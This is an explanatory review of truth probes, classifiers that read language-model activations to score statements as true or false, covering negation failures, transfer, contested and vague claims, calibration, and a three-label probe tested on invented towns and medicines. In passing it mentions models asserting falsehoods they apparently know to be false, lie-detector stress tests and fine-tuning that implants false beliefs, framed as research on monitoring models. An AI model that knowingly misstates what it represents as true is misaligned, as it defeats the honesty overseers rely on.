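# Truth probes on contested, vague and value-laden claims

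## What is a truth probe, and what claims is it trained on?

A truth probe is a small classifier that scores a statement as true or false using the numbers a language model computes while processing it. The probe doesn't use the model's own answer, because researchers wanted a check that would still work when that answer is wrong. Language models sometimes output falsehoods because they lack the right information, and sometimes even when other evidence suggests they had it.

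According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to study image classifiers, and Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell applied the idea to the truth of sentences in 2023. Most work since then has used facts with undisputed answers, such as which country a city is in. People also make claims that are harder to settle, such as that a minimum wage has a certain effect, that a man of middling height is tall, that a war is wrong, or that a candidate will win an election. What a probe's score means for those claims depends on how researchers build the probe and which statements they train it on.

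### From statement to score

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list for every token based on that token and the ones before it. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in Poulis, Crovella and Terzi's *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers.

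To build a probe, a researcher collects statements with known labels, runs each one through the model and saves one activation per statement. This usually comes from the final token, often the full stop, because the model has processed the whole sentence only at that point. The choice of layer and any instruction placed before the statement both affect the result. The researcher then trains an ordinary classifier on the saved activations and their labels, without changing the language model.

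An activation is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A linear probe places a flat boundary in that space to separate true statements from false ones as well as possible. The truth direction is perpendicular to this boundary, and a statement's score depends only on how far along that direction its activation lies.

The simplest way to find such a direction uses two averages. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, took the mean activation of the true statements, μ⁺, and the mean activation of the false ones, μ⁻, and subtracted:

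θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

score(x) = σ(θ · (x − m)), with m = (μ⁺ + μ⁻)/2 and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the activation of a new statement and m is the midpoint between the two means. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The logistic function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. A statement level with the midpoint scores 0.5.

Suppose activations had only two numbers. The true training statements average (2, 1), the false ones average (0, 1), and all of them have a second number between 0 and 2. The truth direction is then (2, 0) and the midpoint is (1, 1). Suppose a new statement has the activation (1.2, 5). Subtracting the midpoint leaves (0.2, 4), and the dot product with the truth direction is 2 × 0.2 + 0 × 4 = 0.4. The probe's output is σ(0.4), or about 0.60, which is slightly on the "true" side of 0.5.

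But this statement lies far from everything in the training data. Its second number is 5, which the formula multiplies by zero, so it gets the same 0.60 as a statement at (1.2, 1), well within the training data. A linear probe gives every input a score, even a recipe or half a question, because the formula has no way to return "does not apply". The 0.60 is also not necessarily a probability of 60%. If the model's activations were all twice as large, the same procedure would give this statement 0.83.

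Other probes differ in how they find the direction. Logistic regression adjusts the direction until the scores fit the training labels as closely as possible, which can tilt it away from the line between the two means. Contrast-consistent search uses no true/false labels. It takes pairs of opposite statements and looks for a direction along which the statements in each pair lie far apart. Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network, whose boundary can curve. These probes also return a score for any input.

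Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, while a value near 0 means that the probe ranks statements backwards. AUROC measures only the order of the scores, so a probe that gave every true statement 0.52 and every false one 0.51 would have a perfect AUROC. The harder test is transfer, or how well a probe trained on one kind of statement works on another. A probe can learn to detect anything that happens to accompany truth in its training set, and only testing it on a different set will reveal this.

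### Simple, uncontroversial, unambiguous

Marks and Tegmark's datasets have become standard in this field. Most consist of statements made from templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" and "x is larger than y". Other sets contain these statements negated with "not" or joined in pairs with "and" or "or". For harder tests, Marks and Tegmark added Azaria and Mitchell's claims about companies, such as where a firm has its headquarters, and two larger collections of assorted facts.

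They explicitly required statements in the template sets to be "simple, uncontroversial, and unambiguous". They wanted to study how a model represents truth, separately from how much it knows, so they used only statements whose truth the models were very likely to grasp. If a probe fails on the location of Paris, the cause is unlikely to be a gap in the model's knowledge, whereas a failure on the causes of inflation could have several explanations.

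Marks and Tegmark's results are three years old and limited to LLaMA-2, which later models have long since overtaken. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions, true and false statements formed visibly separate clusters. Probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy. Marks and Tegmark also tested whether adding the truth direction to the activations of false statements made the model label them TRUE. A mean-difference direction from city statements and their negations moved the 13-billion-parameter model's output 85% of the way from its usual response to false statements towards its response to true ones, and 97% of the way in the reverse experiment. The direction from logistic regression moved the output only 33% and 52% of the way, although the two probes classified about equally well.

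The probes might have learned which sentences are likely to occur in text rather than which are true, since truth and text probability correlate at 0.95 among the affirmative translations. Among the negated translations, however, the correlation is −0.89, and probes trained only on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on sets with a negative correlation. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested how accurately a classifier could label statements from their wording alone, without a language model. It reached 0.97 to 0.99 accuracy on the number comparisons, so a probe's high accuracy within those sets is weak evidence that it detects truth. When the wording classifier was trained on the number sets and tested on translations, its accuracy fell to 0.49, about chance, while the published truth probes reached 0.97. Most of the evidence that the probes detect more than wording therefore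 comes from the transfer results.

It is less clear why a model would develop a truth direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed one possible route with a toy one-layer model. If true statements tend to appear in text with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones, telling the two apart helps the model predict what comes next.

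### What happens when the statement says "not"

The best-known failure of truth probes involves negation. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes, trained on affirmative statements, failed on negated versions of them.

Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed an explanation in *Truth Is Universal* (2024). They argued that true and false statements separate along two directions. Along a general direction, g, true statements lie on the positive side whether or not they contain "not". Along a polarity direction, p, true statements lie on the positive side if they are affirmative and on the negative side if they are negated. In simplified form, going from false to true shifts the activation by g + p for an affirmative statement and g − p for a negated one.

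A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns g + p as its truth direction. If g and p are perpendicular, the gap between its scores for true and false negated statements is |g|² − |p|², the squared length of g minus that of p. When g and p are equally strong, the gap is zero and the probe does no better than chance on negated statements. When p is stronger, the probe scores false negated statements above true ones. Training on both affirmative and negated statements cancels p, which fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that adding negated city statements improved transfer to other negated statements.

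Poulis and colleagues observed this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on city statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards, but their AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. The polarity direction accounted for more of the truth-related variation than the general direction in early layers (about 0.38 against 0.1 at layer 7). The two were level at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, and the general direction accounted for more after that. This evidence suggests that the two-dimensional picture describes a temporary stage of the computation.

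Model size and quality also matter. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations, in eight Llama models. The probes transferred on none of the six topics in the two Llama-2-7B models, on four in the Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B models, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-trained version. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5, the level expected by chance, as a success, so these counts make the transfer look better than it was.

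They concluded that the inconsistency lies in the weaker models and that the probes are good enough. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, attributed it to the probe. They trained fresh probes on negated statements, found true and false as separable as before, and inferred that negation had not degraded the model's representations. The two findings are compatible because they come from different tests. True and false negated statements can separate cleanly along one direction while a probe trained on affirmative statements, which uses a different direction, misclassifies them. That misclassification is what matters to anyone who wants to use one probe on text that mixes affirmative and negated statements.

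### Compounds, questions and counting

Probes did better on statements joined by "and" or "or". Bao and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on single statements in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on joined statements. All four kinds beat chance on every topic, though they did worse on "or" than on "and" for animals, chemical elements and translations.

Bao and colleagues then tested the same probes, still trained only on simple facts, on questions with proposed answers. The probes beat chance on both expert-level multiple-choice questions and trivia. On the expert questions, they generally ranked answers better than probes trained on that type of question. For the trivia, the team had the model produce 20 answers to each question and kept only those that a probe scored above 0.5. This raised the share of correct answers from 55.29% to 64.06%. The improvement was limited because the probe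 kept 80.26% of the answers, including about 93% of the right ones and nearly two-thirds of the wrong ones.

Transfer gets worse when judging a statement takes several steps. Poulis and colleagues used sentences of the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The model's activations therefore did contain the information, but in a direction the first probe had not learned. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did worse on sums with two, and worse still on sums with three.

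The choice of training set can matter even more. According to *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, scored between 0.39 and 0.66 AUROC on three other question sets. On a fourth set they did worse than chance, although a probe trained on that set reached 0.99. Training on several sets together raised transfer by 23 to 42 percentage points in the instruction-trained models for which the paper gives figures. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained across all its domains did well on all of them, while some probes with narrower training failed outside the domains they were trained on. As late as November 2026, *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) described transfer between datasets as "challenging". Broader training therefore helps, but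 a probe may still fail on kinds of claims it wasn't trained on.

### Falsehoods that sound right

A second weakness of the early datasets is that many of their falsehoods are obvious. Azaria and Mitchell made most of theirs by swapping in a random wrong value, which produced sentences such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Real errors are rarely so obvious. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated the original experiment on two small models from Meta, got nearly identical results, and then built two harder tests.

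For the first test, they used the model under study to measure how predictable each false version of a sentence was, and chose from those that were about as predictable as the true version or more so. They also dropped any fact whose true version the model rated as unlikely, assuming it had never learned that fact. For the second test, the model wrote the statements itself. They asked it each trivia question ten times, kept the questions it got right about half the time, and used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to mark the answers against a key.

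| Test statements | Llama 2-7b (layer 16) | OPT-6.7b (layer 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Original true/false set | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Plausible falsehoods, probe trained on the original set | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Plausible falsehoods, probe trained on plausible falsehoods | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| The model's own trivia answers, probe trained on such answers | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The figures are average accuracies, and guessing gives about 0.5. Plausible falsehoods lower the probes' accuracy by several points, but the probes still work. They nearly fail on the model's own answers, even though they had trained on the same type of material, so poor transfer cannot be the whole explanation. Part of the reason is probably how Servedio and colleagues picked the questions. When a model gives the right answer five times in ten, its activations may contain little for any probe to find. Those are also the cases where a user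 would most want help. Both models are small and old, and a larger one might do better.

A probe's performance depends on the form of statements as well as their content. Haller and colleagues took statements on which probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 and added typos, scrambled the word order or translated them into French and Spanish. Even when they retrained the probes on the altered text, true and false statements became harder to separate. This separation declined fastest in the largest model they compared, which has 70 billion parameters.

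### What the selection leaves out

Even the harder tests use questions with known answers. Marks and Tegmark left out ambiguous and disputed cases when they assembled their data. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the translations by hand and deleted words with more than one good English equivalent. For the cities, they used a list of widely recognised countries. One of their larger collections, CommonClaim, came with human labels of true, false or neither, and a note wherever the labellers disagreed. They kept only the statements that everyone had marked true or everyone had marked false.

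This was sensible for their purpose, but they acknowledge that with such data they cannot distinguish truth from similar properties such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable". In almost every row of the template sets, the true statement is also the one that most people accept and that anyone can look up, so a direction that tracked any of these properties would score equally well. Bao and colleagues suspect that their probes capture an overlap between accepted belief and fact. TruthfulQA does include questions where popular belief is wrong, but its answer key still relies on points that informed people regard as settled.

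The training sets contain hardly any disputed claims. Their templates produce no moral claims or forecasts, and no borderline statements either, since a number between fifty-one and ninety-nine is either larger than another or it isn't. A probe trained on these sets will still score all four kinds of claim, but a high AUROC on statements about cities and translations doesn't show what those scores track.

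Marks and Tegmark's dataset still includes at least one contested statement, "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine". Russia annexed the city in 2014 and has governed it since, while most governments still count it as Ukrainian. The dataset allows only one label per statement, and Marks and Tegmark list this one as true.

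## What should a probe report when a claim has no easy answer?

A claim about which country Sevastopol belongs to is hard to label because governments disagree about the answer. Other claims are hard to label because nobody has the facts, or because one of their words has no sharp boundary. A truth probe returns a single number for each of these claims. The meaning of that number depends on why the claim is hard to label and on what the probe has learned to detect.

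### Why a claim can be hard

| Why there is no easy answer | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know | "Bissau is in Congo", for a model whose training text rarely mentioned Bissau | Looking at a map |
| Nobody knows | "The Milky Way has an even number of stars" | A count that no one can make |
| Experts disagree | "Most people won't benefit from taking multivitamins" | Better evidence, or agreement on how to weigh it |
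| A word is vague | "A man who is 178 cm tall is tall" | A decision about how to use "tall" |
| The sentence is ambiguous | "The bank is a long way off" | Asking which kind of bank |
| The claim is only approximately true | "Light travels at 300,000 km per second" | Saying how much precision matters |
| The claim expresses a value | "Eating meat is wrong" | Moral argument, if anything |
| The claim concerns the future | "Bitcoin's price will be higher in 30 days" | Waiting |

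The Bissau claim comes from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2026), and the ones about stars and multivitamins come from Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024).

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) recommends that a model decline to answer or consult an outside source when it lacks knowledge, and ask the user what they meant when a question is ambiguous. Neither response helps with the Bitcoin claim. Aggarwal points out in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) that supplying a missing fact makes some questions answerable, but no search can reveal an outcome that is still a matter of chance. Philosophers also disagree about whether borderline statements, moral claims and forecasts are true or false at all.

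Approximate truth is easy to confuse with uncertainty. The claim that light travels at 300,000 km per second is wrong by about 0.07%, since the exact speed is 299,792.458 km per second. Someone who knows the exact speed is certain that the claim is false but close. Romero (2026), in *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements*, measures this closeness by the gap between the asserted value and the measured one. For a claim with several parts, Romero averages the parts, giving more weight to the relevant ones. A claim with three equally relevant parts, two accurate and one completely wrong, would get 0.67. This score is not a probability, since a claim that is 67% likely to be true may turn out to be wrong in every part. The score also depends on a scale of error and on relevance weights, and Romero offers no unique method for choosing either.

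Existing datasets often mix these cases. *Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023) has a "controversial" category for subjective questions whose answers depend on the person, such as what true happiness means. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023), however, separates "completely subjective" questions from those with "no scientific consensus". *TruthEval* (2024) labels 123 of its 173 controversies "unknown", 43 false and 7 true. A probe trained on the "unknown" label would learn whatever those 123 claims have in common, which might only be that their subjects are controversial.

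### What a score could track

A high score could mean that a statement is true, that the model has high credence in it, that most texts agree with it, or that the model's current persona would assert it. For "Paris is in France", all four are true, so training on such statements can't distinguish between them.

Misconceptions can help show whether a probe tracks truth or what most texts say. *TruthEval* defines them as false statements that most people continue to believe. If the training text repeats a misconception more often than it corrects it, a probe will score the misconception high if it tracks what most texts say and low if it tracks truth.

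A model's credence can also differ from the truth. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts in models by fine-tuning them. On those facts, a probe for the model's credence and a probe for truth should give opposite readings. The paper's truth probes often favoured the implanted falsehoods on multiple-choice questions. But they also did so for the original model, before fine-tuning, so the unfamiliar format may explain much of the result.

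A persona can separate what a model asserts from what it believes. A model playing a medieval astronomer should assert that the Sun goes round the Earth, whatever its own credence. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a probe that separates claims people of a past era believed from claims that counted as false even then. The probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, which suggests that a model can represent what people once believed separately from what is true. The paper warns that its truth probe might be tracking coherence or likelihood.

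A probe may also track the answer a model is about to give instead of the correct one. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), earlier research found that training a probe only on cases where the model answers truthfully doesn't show which of the two it tracks. When the model answered untruthfully, middle-layer probes usually gave the correct answer, while later-layer probes sometimes matched the model's output.

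One practical way to define a model's own view is by its usual behaviour. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses "default belief" for a stance that the ordinary assistant persona asserts consistently across five sampled answers when it has no incentive to lie. This definition needs no answer key, so it also works for disputed claims, but it treats one persona's assertions as the model's belief. The study dropped every question on which the assistant was wrong, so its tests can't separate default belief from truth.

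On a disputed claim, the truth, the model's credence, the balance of opinion in texts and the view of a character the model is playing can all differ. Suppose that multivitamins do help most people, that the model has a credence of 0.3 that they do, that texts are evenly split, and that a prompt has the model play a supplement salesman. A probe score of 0.3 could correctly measure the model's credence, 0.5 the split in the texts, and 0.9 the salesman's view.

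### Four statements that score 0.5

Suppose a probe gives 0.5 to four statements, and a user reads each score as "fifty-fifty".

The first claim is "Bissau is in Congo". The model has too little information about Bissau, the capital of Guinea-Bissau. The user might conclude that the question is open, even though an atlas would settle it.

The best possible score for the claim "The next toss of this fair coin will land heads" is 0.5. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) explains that no additional context or training data would allow a better prediction. A user who takes the score as a sign that the model lacks knowledge might waste money on a larger one.

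The claim "A man who is 178 cm tall is tall" already gives the man's height, and a more precise measurement, such as 178.2 cm, would not settle whether he is tall. Treating a probe's output of 0.5 as a probability wrongly suggests that he might turn out to be tall if someone measured him more carefully.

Finally, suppose half the experts on multivitamins give the claim a credence of 0.95 and the other half give it 0.05. The average is 0.5, a credence that no expert holds. A user who sees only the average might conclude that the experts are undecided, or that nobody has studied the claim, when each camp thinks the evidence is strong.

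Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note that a score of 0.5 could mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't tell true from false for that claim.

Uncertain events don't always produce middling numbers. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, prompted to toss a coin, gave the word "heads" a probability of 1.0. These were output probabilities rather than probe scores, but they show that a model can put all its probability on one word even when that word describes the outcome of a random event.

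Researchers need known answers to check whether a probe is calibrated, meaning that claims scored 0.7 turn out true about 70% of the time. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) found that probes on older models were better calibrated than the models' own answers. But calibration may not carry over to other subjects. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a probe that was well calibrated on factual questions. On a set of maths problems, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its scores could no longer be read as probabilities. It also failed to detect wrong answers that the model gave consistently. Researchers can recalibrate the probe for maths using known answers, but they have no such answers for disputed claims.

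### When does an internal state count as a belief?

Even if we can't show that a probe tracks truth on claims with no easy answer, it might still track the model's beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

**Accuracy** means that the state is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. For credences, Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy under a strictly proper scoring rule, which rewards people for reporting their actual credence. One such rule, based on the Brier score, pays 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if a claim is true and 1 − x² if it is false, where x is the reported credence. Someone whose actual credence is p expects

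p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²),

which is highest at x = p. With a credence of 0.7, reporting 0.7 earns 79 cents on average, while reporting 1 earns 70 cents.

An accuracy test can score a probe's answer only if the tester knows whether the claim is true. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore exclude claims such as "humans have free will" and "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" from these tests. They compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, which starts with questions such as whether there are chairs in the room and leaves monetary policy for later.

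**Coherence** requires related scores to fit together. A claim and its negation should have scores that add up to 1, and "A and B" should never score above A alone. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning shouldn't change its score. We can check these rules without knowing whether the claims are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a probe's scores are incoherent if it gives each possibility 0.8. Some theories of vagueness reject these rules for borderline statements.

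Passing the test is weak evidence of belief, since things other than beliefs can also be coherent. In the multivitamin example, the experts' average credence is 0.5 for the claim and 0.5 for its negation, which add up to 1. More generally, if every expert's credences obey the laws of probability, so does their average. A probe that tracks average opinion could therefore pass every coherence test.

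The evidence on whether models' probabilities are coherent is mixed. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested models on claims with indeterminate truth values and found that their probabilities broke basic rules of probability. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models' beliefs were rarely exactly coherent, but most of the beliefs it measured needed only modest adjustment to become so, and for many purposes the size of the adjustment matters more than whether one is needed.

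**Uniformity** requires the same method of reading the model's state to work across subjects. If it held, a probe trained on claims about cities could read a model's beliefs about economics. But confirming this requires economic claims with known answers, which are the least disputed ones. Testing on settled claims from the same field reduces the extrapolation to disputed claims but doesn't eliminate it. Probes transfer unevenly even between datasets of plain facts, which is a reason to be cautious about that extrapolation.

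**Use** means that the model relies on the state to produce its output. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes the model recommend a newspaper instead, that is evidence of use.

The same experiment is possible with a disputed claim, and it doesn't require a label. A researcher could shift the activation for "a higher minimum wage reduces employment" towards "true" and see whether the model's advice to a city council changes. But a change wouldn't show that the direction represents the model's credence, because the model might also base its advice on what most economists say or on what its persona favours.

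Behaviour can also help test whether a model uses a belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's underlying belief about a case from many different responses, then measures how well that belief predicts the rest of its behaviour. Asking the best models for a probability recovered over 90% of that predictive performance, but the answers of weak models were a much poorer summary. Asking a strong model for its credence is therefore a simpler alternative to using a probe, at least when the model has no reason to misreport.

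When claims have no agreed labels, researchers can check only coherence and use, and a probe that tracks common opinion instead of truth could satisfy both conditions. They have to establish accuracy and uniformity on settled claims and then assume that these hold elsewhere.

### Can a probe tell ignorance from chance?

A probe's score would be easier to interpret if it came with the reason for the uncertainty. Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more knowledge would remove it and aleatoric if it wouldn't, but the boundary depends on what is measured. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two classes that overlap on one measurement. The uncertainty is irreducible until someone adds a second measurement that separates them.

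In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) looked in a model's activations for a difference between uncertainty due to missing knowledge and irreducible uncertainty. Only one continuation of "Vänern is the largest lake in" is correct, so uncertainty there reflects missing knowledge. Many continuations of "Vänern is" are reasonable, so some uncertainty is irreducible. To label the two kinds in ordinary text, they took words that were hard for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to predict and ran the same text through a larger LLaMA model. They counted the small model's uncertainty as missing knowledge if the larger model was nearly certain, and as irreducible if the larger model was about as uncertain as the small one.

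Linear probes on the small model's activations separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94 on Wikipedia articles. The small model's own uncertainty barely separated them, with an AUROC of 0.54. Without retraining, the probes reached 0.79 to 0.88 on computer code, European Parliament proceedings and question-and-answer forums. These figures exclude the cases in between. When Ahdritz and colleagues included those cases, accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75%.

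The larger model is an imperfect proxy for what can be known, since it may also lack the relevant knowledge. A sentence can also have many possible next words without describing an undetermined event. For example, "Vänern is" can continue in many ways even though every relevant fact about the lake is known. The experiment is good evidence that activations distinguish missing knowledge from open-ended wording, but it provides little evidence about coin tosses or disputed claims.

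In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes on six recent models to recognise three kinds of unanswerable question: maths problems with a missing quantity, questions about a passage that lacks the answer, and questions nobody can answer, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?" Probes transferred well between two datasets of maths problems (0.77 to 0.97) and between two datasets of passages (0.77 to 0.90). But a probe trained on one set of questions nobody can answer scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the maths datasets.

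That looks like a separate representation for "nobody knows", but the wording of the questions could explain it. A classifier that saw only the words reached 0.94 on those questions. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the activations that the words could predict, probes still recognised such questions, at 0.81 to 0.92. But transfer to the maths problems now rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. They regard the issue as unresolved. Their second dataset of unknowns also combines forecasts, unsolved problems and controversies, so even a result that ruled out wording wouldn't show whether a probe can tell those apart.

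Ambiguity seems easier to detect, at least in medical questions. *Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) used a language model to rewrite clear questions as vague ones and found that a linear boundary separated the activations for the two versions. The paper treats this ambiguity as irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty, although its remedy is to ask the patient for the missing details. A probe trained on these labels and one trained on coin tosses would both be described as detecting aleatoric uncertainty, but a high score would be a reason to ask for more details in the first case and to accept the uncertainty in the second.

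Models show some ability to recognise chance when asked. Aggarwal gave 12 models questions about prices, sports fixtures and the weather whose answers were meant to be unpredictable. When first asked whether a question was knowable, the models classed it as irreducibly uncertain 90% of the time, and made a prediction in only 0.4% of those cases. Without that prompt, showing the models a professional-looking panel of market data raised the share of predictions on a set of stock-market questions from 6.5% to 54.0%. A probe trained on Aggarwal's questions could easily learn to detect the word "will" instead of unpredictability, because in the sports, weather and cryptocurrency sets every unpredictable question contains that word and none of the answerable ones does.

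## What does a true-or-false probe do with a statement that is neither?

Most truth probes learn from two labels, true and false, so they have no third option for a statement that is neither. One example is "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad made up both names, so a language model can't have learned anything about either place. They argue that common probes misclassify such statements because of an assumption about how a statement relates to its negation, and they built a probe with a third label.

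### Support for a statement and for its negation

The assumption is

P(φ | K) = 1 − P(¬φ | K)

where φ is a statement, ¬φ is its negation and K is what the model learned in training. This is the coherence rule for a claim and its negation. A linear probe builds it in by using a single direction, along which moving away from "true" means moving towards "false". With one cut-off in the middle, the probe classes every statement that isn't true as false.

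Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose three classes instead, with two thresholds, ζ and ξ:

- φ is true if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
- φ is false if P(¬φ | K) ≥ ξ
- φ is neither if P(φ | K) < ζ and P(¬φ | K) < ξ

Suppose both thresholds are 0.8. "Riga is in Latvia" might have a support of 0.99, so it counts as true. The Staakess statement and its negation might each have a support of 0.05, so the statement counts as neither true nor false.

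The equation is harder to reject than this suggests, because the laws of probability require the probabilities for and against a statement to sum to 1. A probe that obeys it can still return "neither". If the threshold for each class is 0.8, a statement with 0.6 for it and 0.4 against it meets neither threshold. The restriction to two classes comes from using a single cut-off. The equation does prevent a probe from distinguishing a statement with almost no support on either side (0.05 and 0.05) from one with plenty of support on both (0.5 and 0.5). Representing that difference takes two numbers that measure something like the amount of evidence instead of probability.

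Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also question treating human labels as if they matched the knowledge encoded in the model, and the usual practice of reading only the last token. In one of their examples, a mean-difference probe on Llama-3-8B correctly classified a false statement as false at its full stop. When the text continued with a question, the probe returned 0.95, or "true", at the closing question mark.

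### Building a probe with three labels

Their own probe is called sAwMIL, short for Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning. They build it in six steps.

1. They treat each statement as a bag that holds the activation of every token at one layer. The label belongs to the whole bag. For a classifier that detects "true", the bags from true statements are positive and all others are negative.
2. They train a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two groups. Every token in a negative bag should fall on the negative side. In a positive bag perhaps only one token carries the signal, so the requirement applies to the bag's average. With ten tokens, one at +1 and nine at −1, the average is −0.8.
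3. They use this first classifier to pick informative tokens from the positive bags. A token stays positive only if its score is in a preset top fraction and it belongs to the part of the sentence that settles the claim. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing before "Latvia" is true or false yet.
4. They discard the bags and train a second support vector machine on the individual tokens with their new labels.
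5. They repeat the process for "false" against the rest and "neither" against the rest.
6. They rescale the three classifiers' scores and combine them with the softmax function, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. Rescaled scores of 1.95 for true, 0 for false and 0.69 for neither become 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20.

These outputs aren't necessarily calibrated, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. They chose a guarantee of at least 90%.

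The method needs held-out statements with known labels, for which they set aside about a fifth of each dataset. For each one, they measure how badly its correct label y fits the probe's output:

misfit(y) = [1 − (p_y − highest p among the other labels)] / 2

A misfit of 0 means the probe gave that label a probability of 100%, and a misfit of 1 means it gave a different label a probability of 100%. For a new statement, the method computes the misfit of each possible label and drops any label whose misfit would rank among the highest 10% of the held-out misfits.

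Suppose the two largest misfits among 19 held-out statements are 0.60 and 0.55. A label then stays in the set if its misfit is at most 0.55.

| Label | Statement A: output | Statement A: misfit | Statement B: output | Statement B: misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| False | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

Statement A gets the set {true}. Statement B gets {true, neither}, and the probe abstains because the set has more than one label. If the probe had fitted the held-out statements better and the limit were 0.40, statement B would get an empty set, and the probe would also abstain. The probe abstains when it does not arrive at a single label, whereas "neither" is a definite result which means that the statement resembles the training statements with that label.

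The guarantee holds only if the new statements and the held-out ones are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mix. A claim about the minimum wage doesn't come from a mix of statements about towns, medicines and word meanings. The 90% is also an average over all labels. On the medical statements, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled nearly all the invented ones correctly but gave 12% of the true ones the single label "false", so coverage among true statements was at most 88%. For some disputed, vague or moral claims, people also disagree about whether there is a right label to cover.

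### Invented towns, medicines and words

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested the probe on 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The models date from 2024 and have about 3 to 15 billion parameters, so they are old and small by current standards. The three datasets contain 7,252 statements about city locations, 6,903 about what medicines treat and 8,500 about word meanings. About half the statements in each contain "not".

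They invented names with a program that learns which groups of letters tend to follow one another in real names. It generated 500 city names. They removed any that appeared in a geographical database, which left 310, and then any for which a web search found a city with a nearly identical name, which left 219. They paired these cities at random with invented countries, and did much the same for medicines, diseases and nouns.

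For comparison, they added conformal prediction to a mean-difference probe trained only on true and false statements, and counted a statement as "neither" if the probe didn't return exactly one label. They also asked the models directly with a multiple-choice prompt. The gap between the two probes on Google's Gemma-2-9B-it is typical.

| Share of invented statements labelled "neither" | Cities | Medicines | Words |
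|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 49% | 18% | 25% |
| Mean-difference probe | 2% | 20% | 23% |
| Three-way probe | 98% | 99% | 98% |

The mean-difference probe labelled 79% of this model's invented city statements "true" and 19% "false". Across models and datasets, it confidently labelled 58% to 98% of invented statements "true" or "false". The three-way probe labelled 94% to 100% of invented statements "neither".

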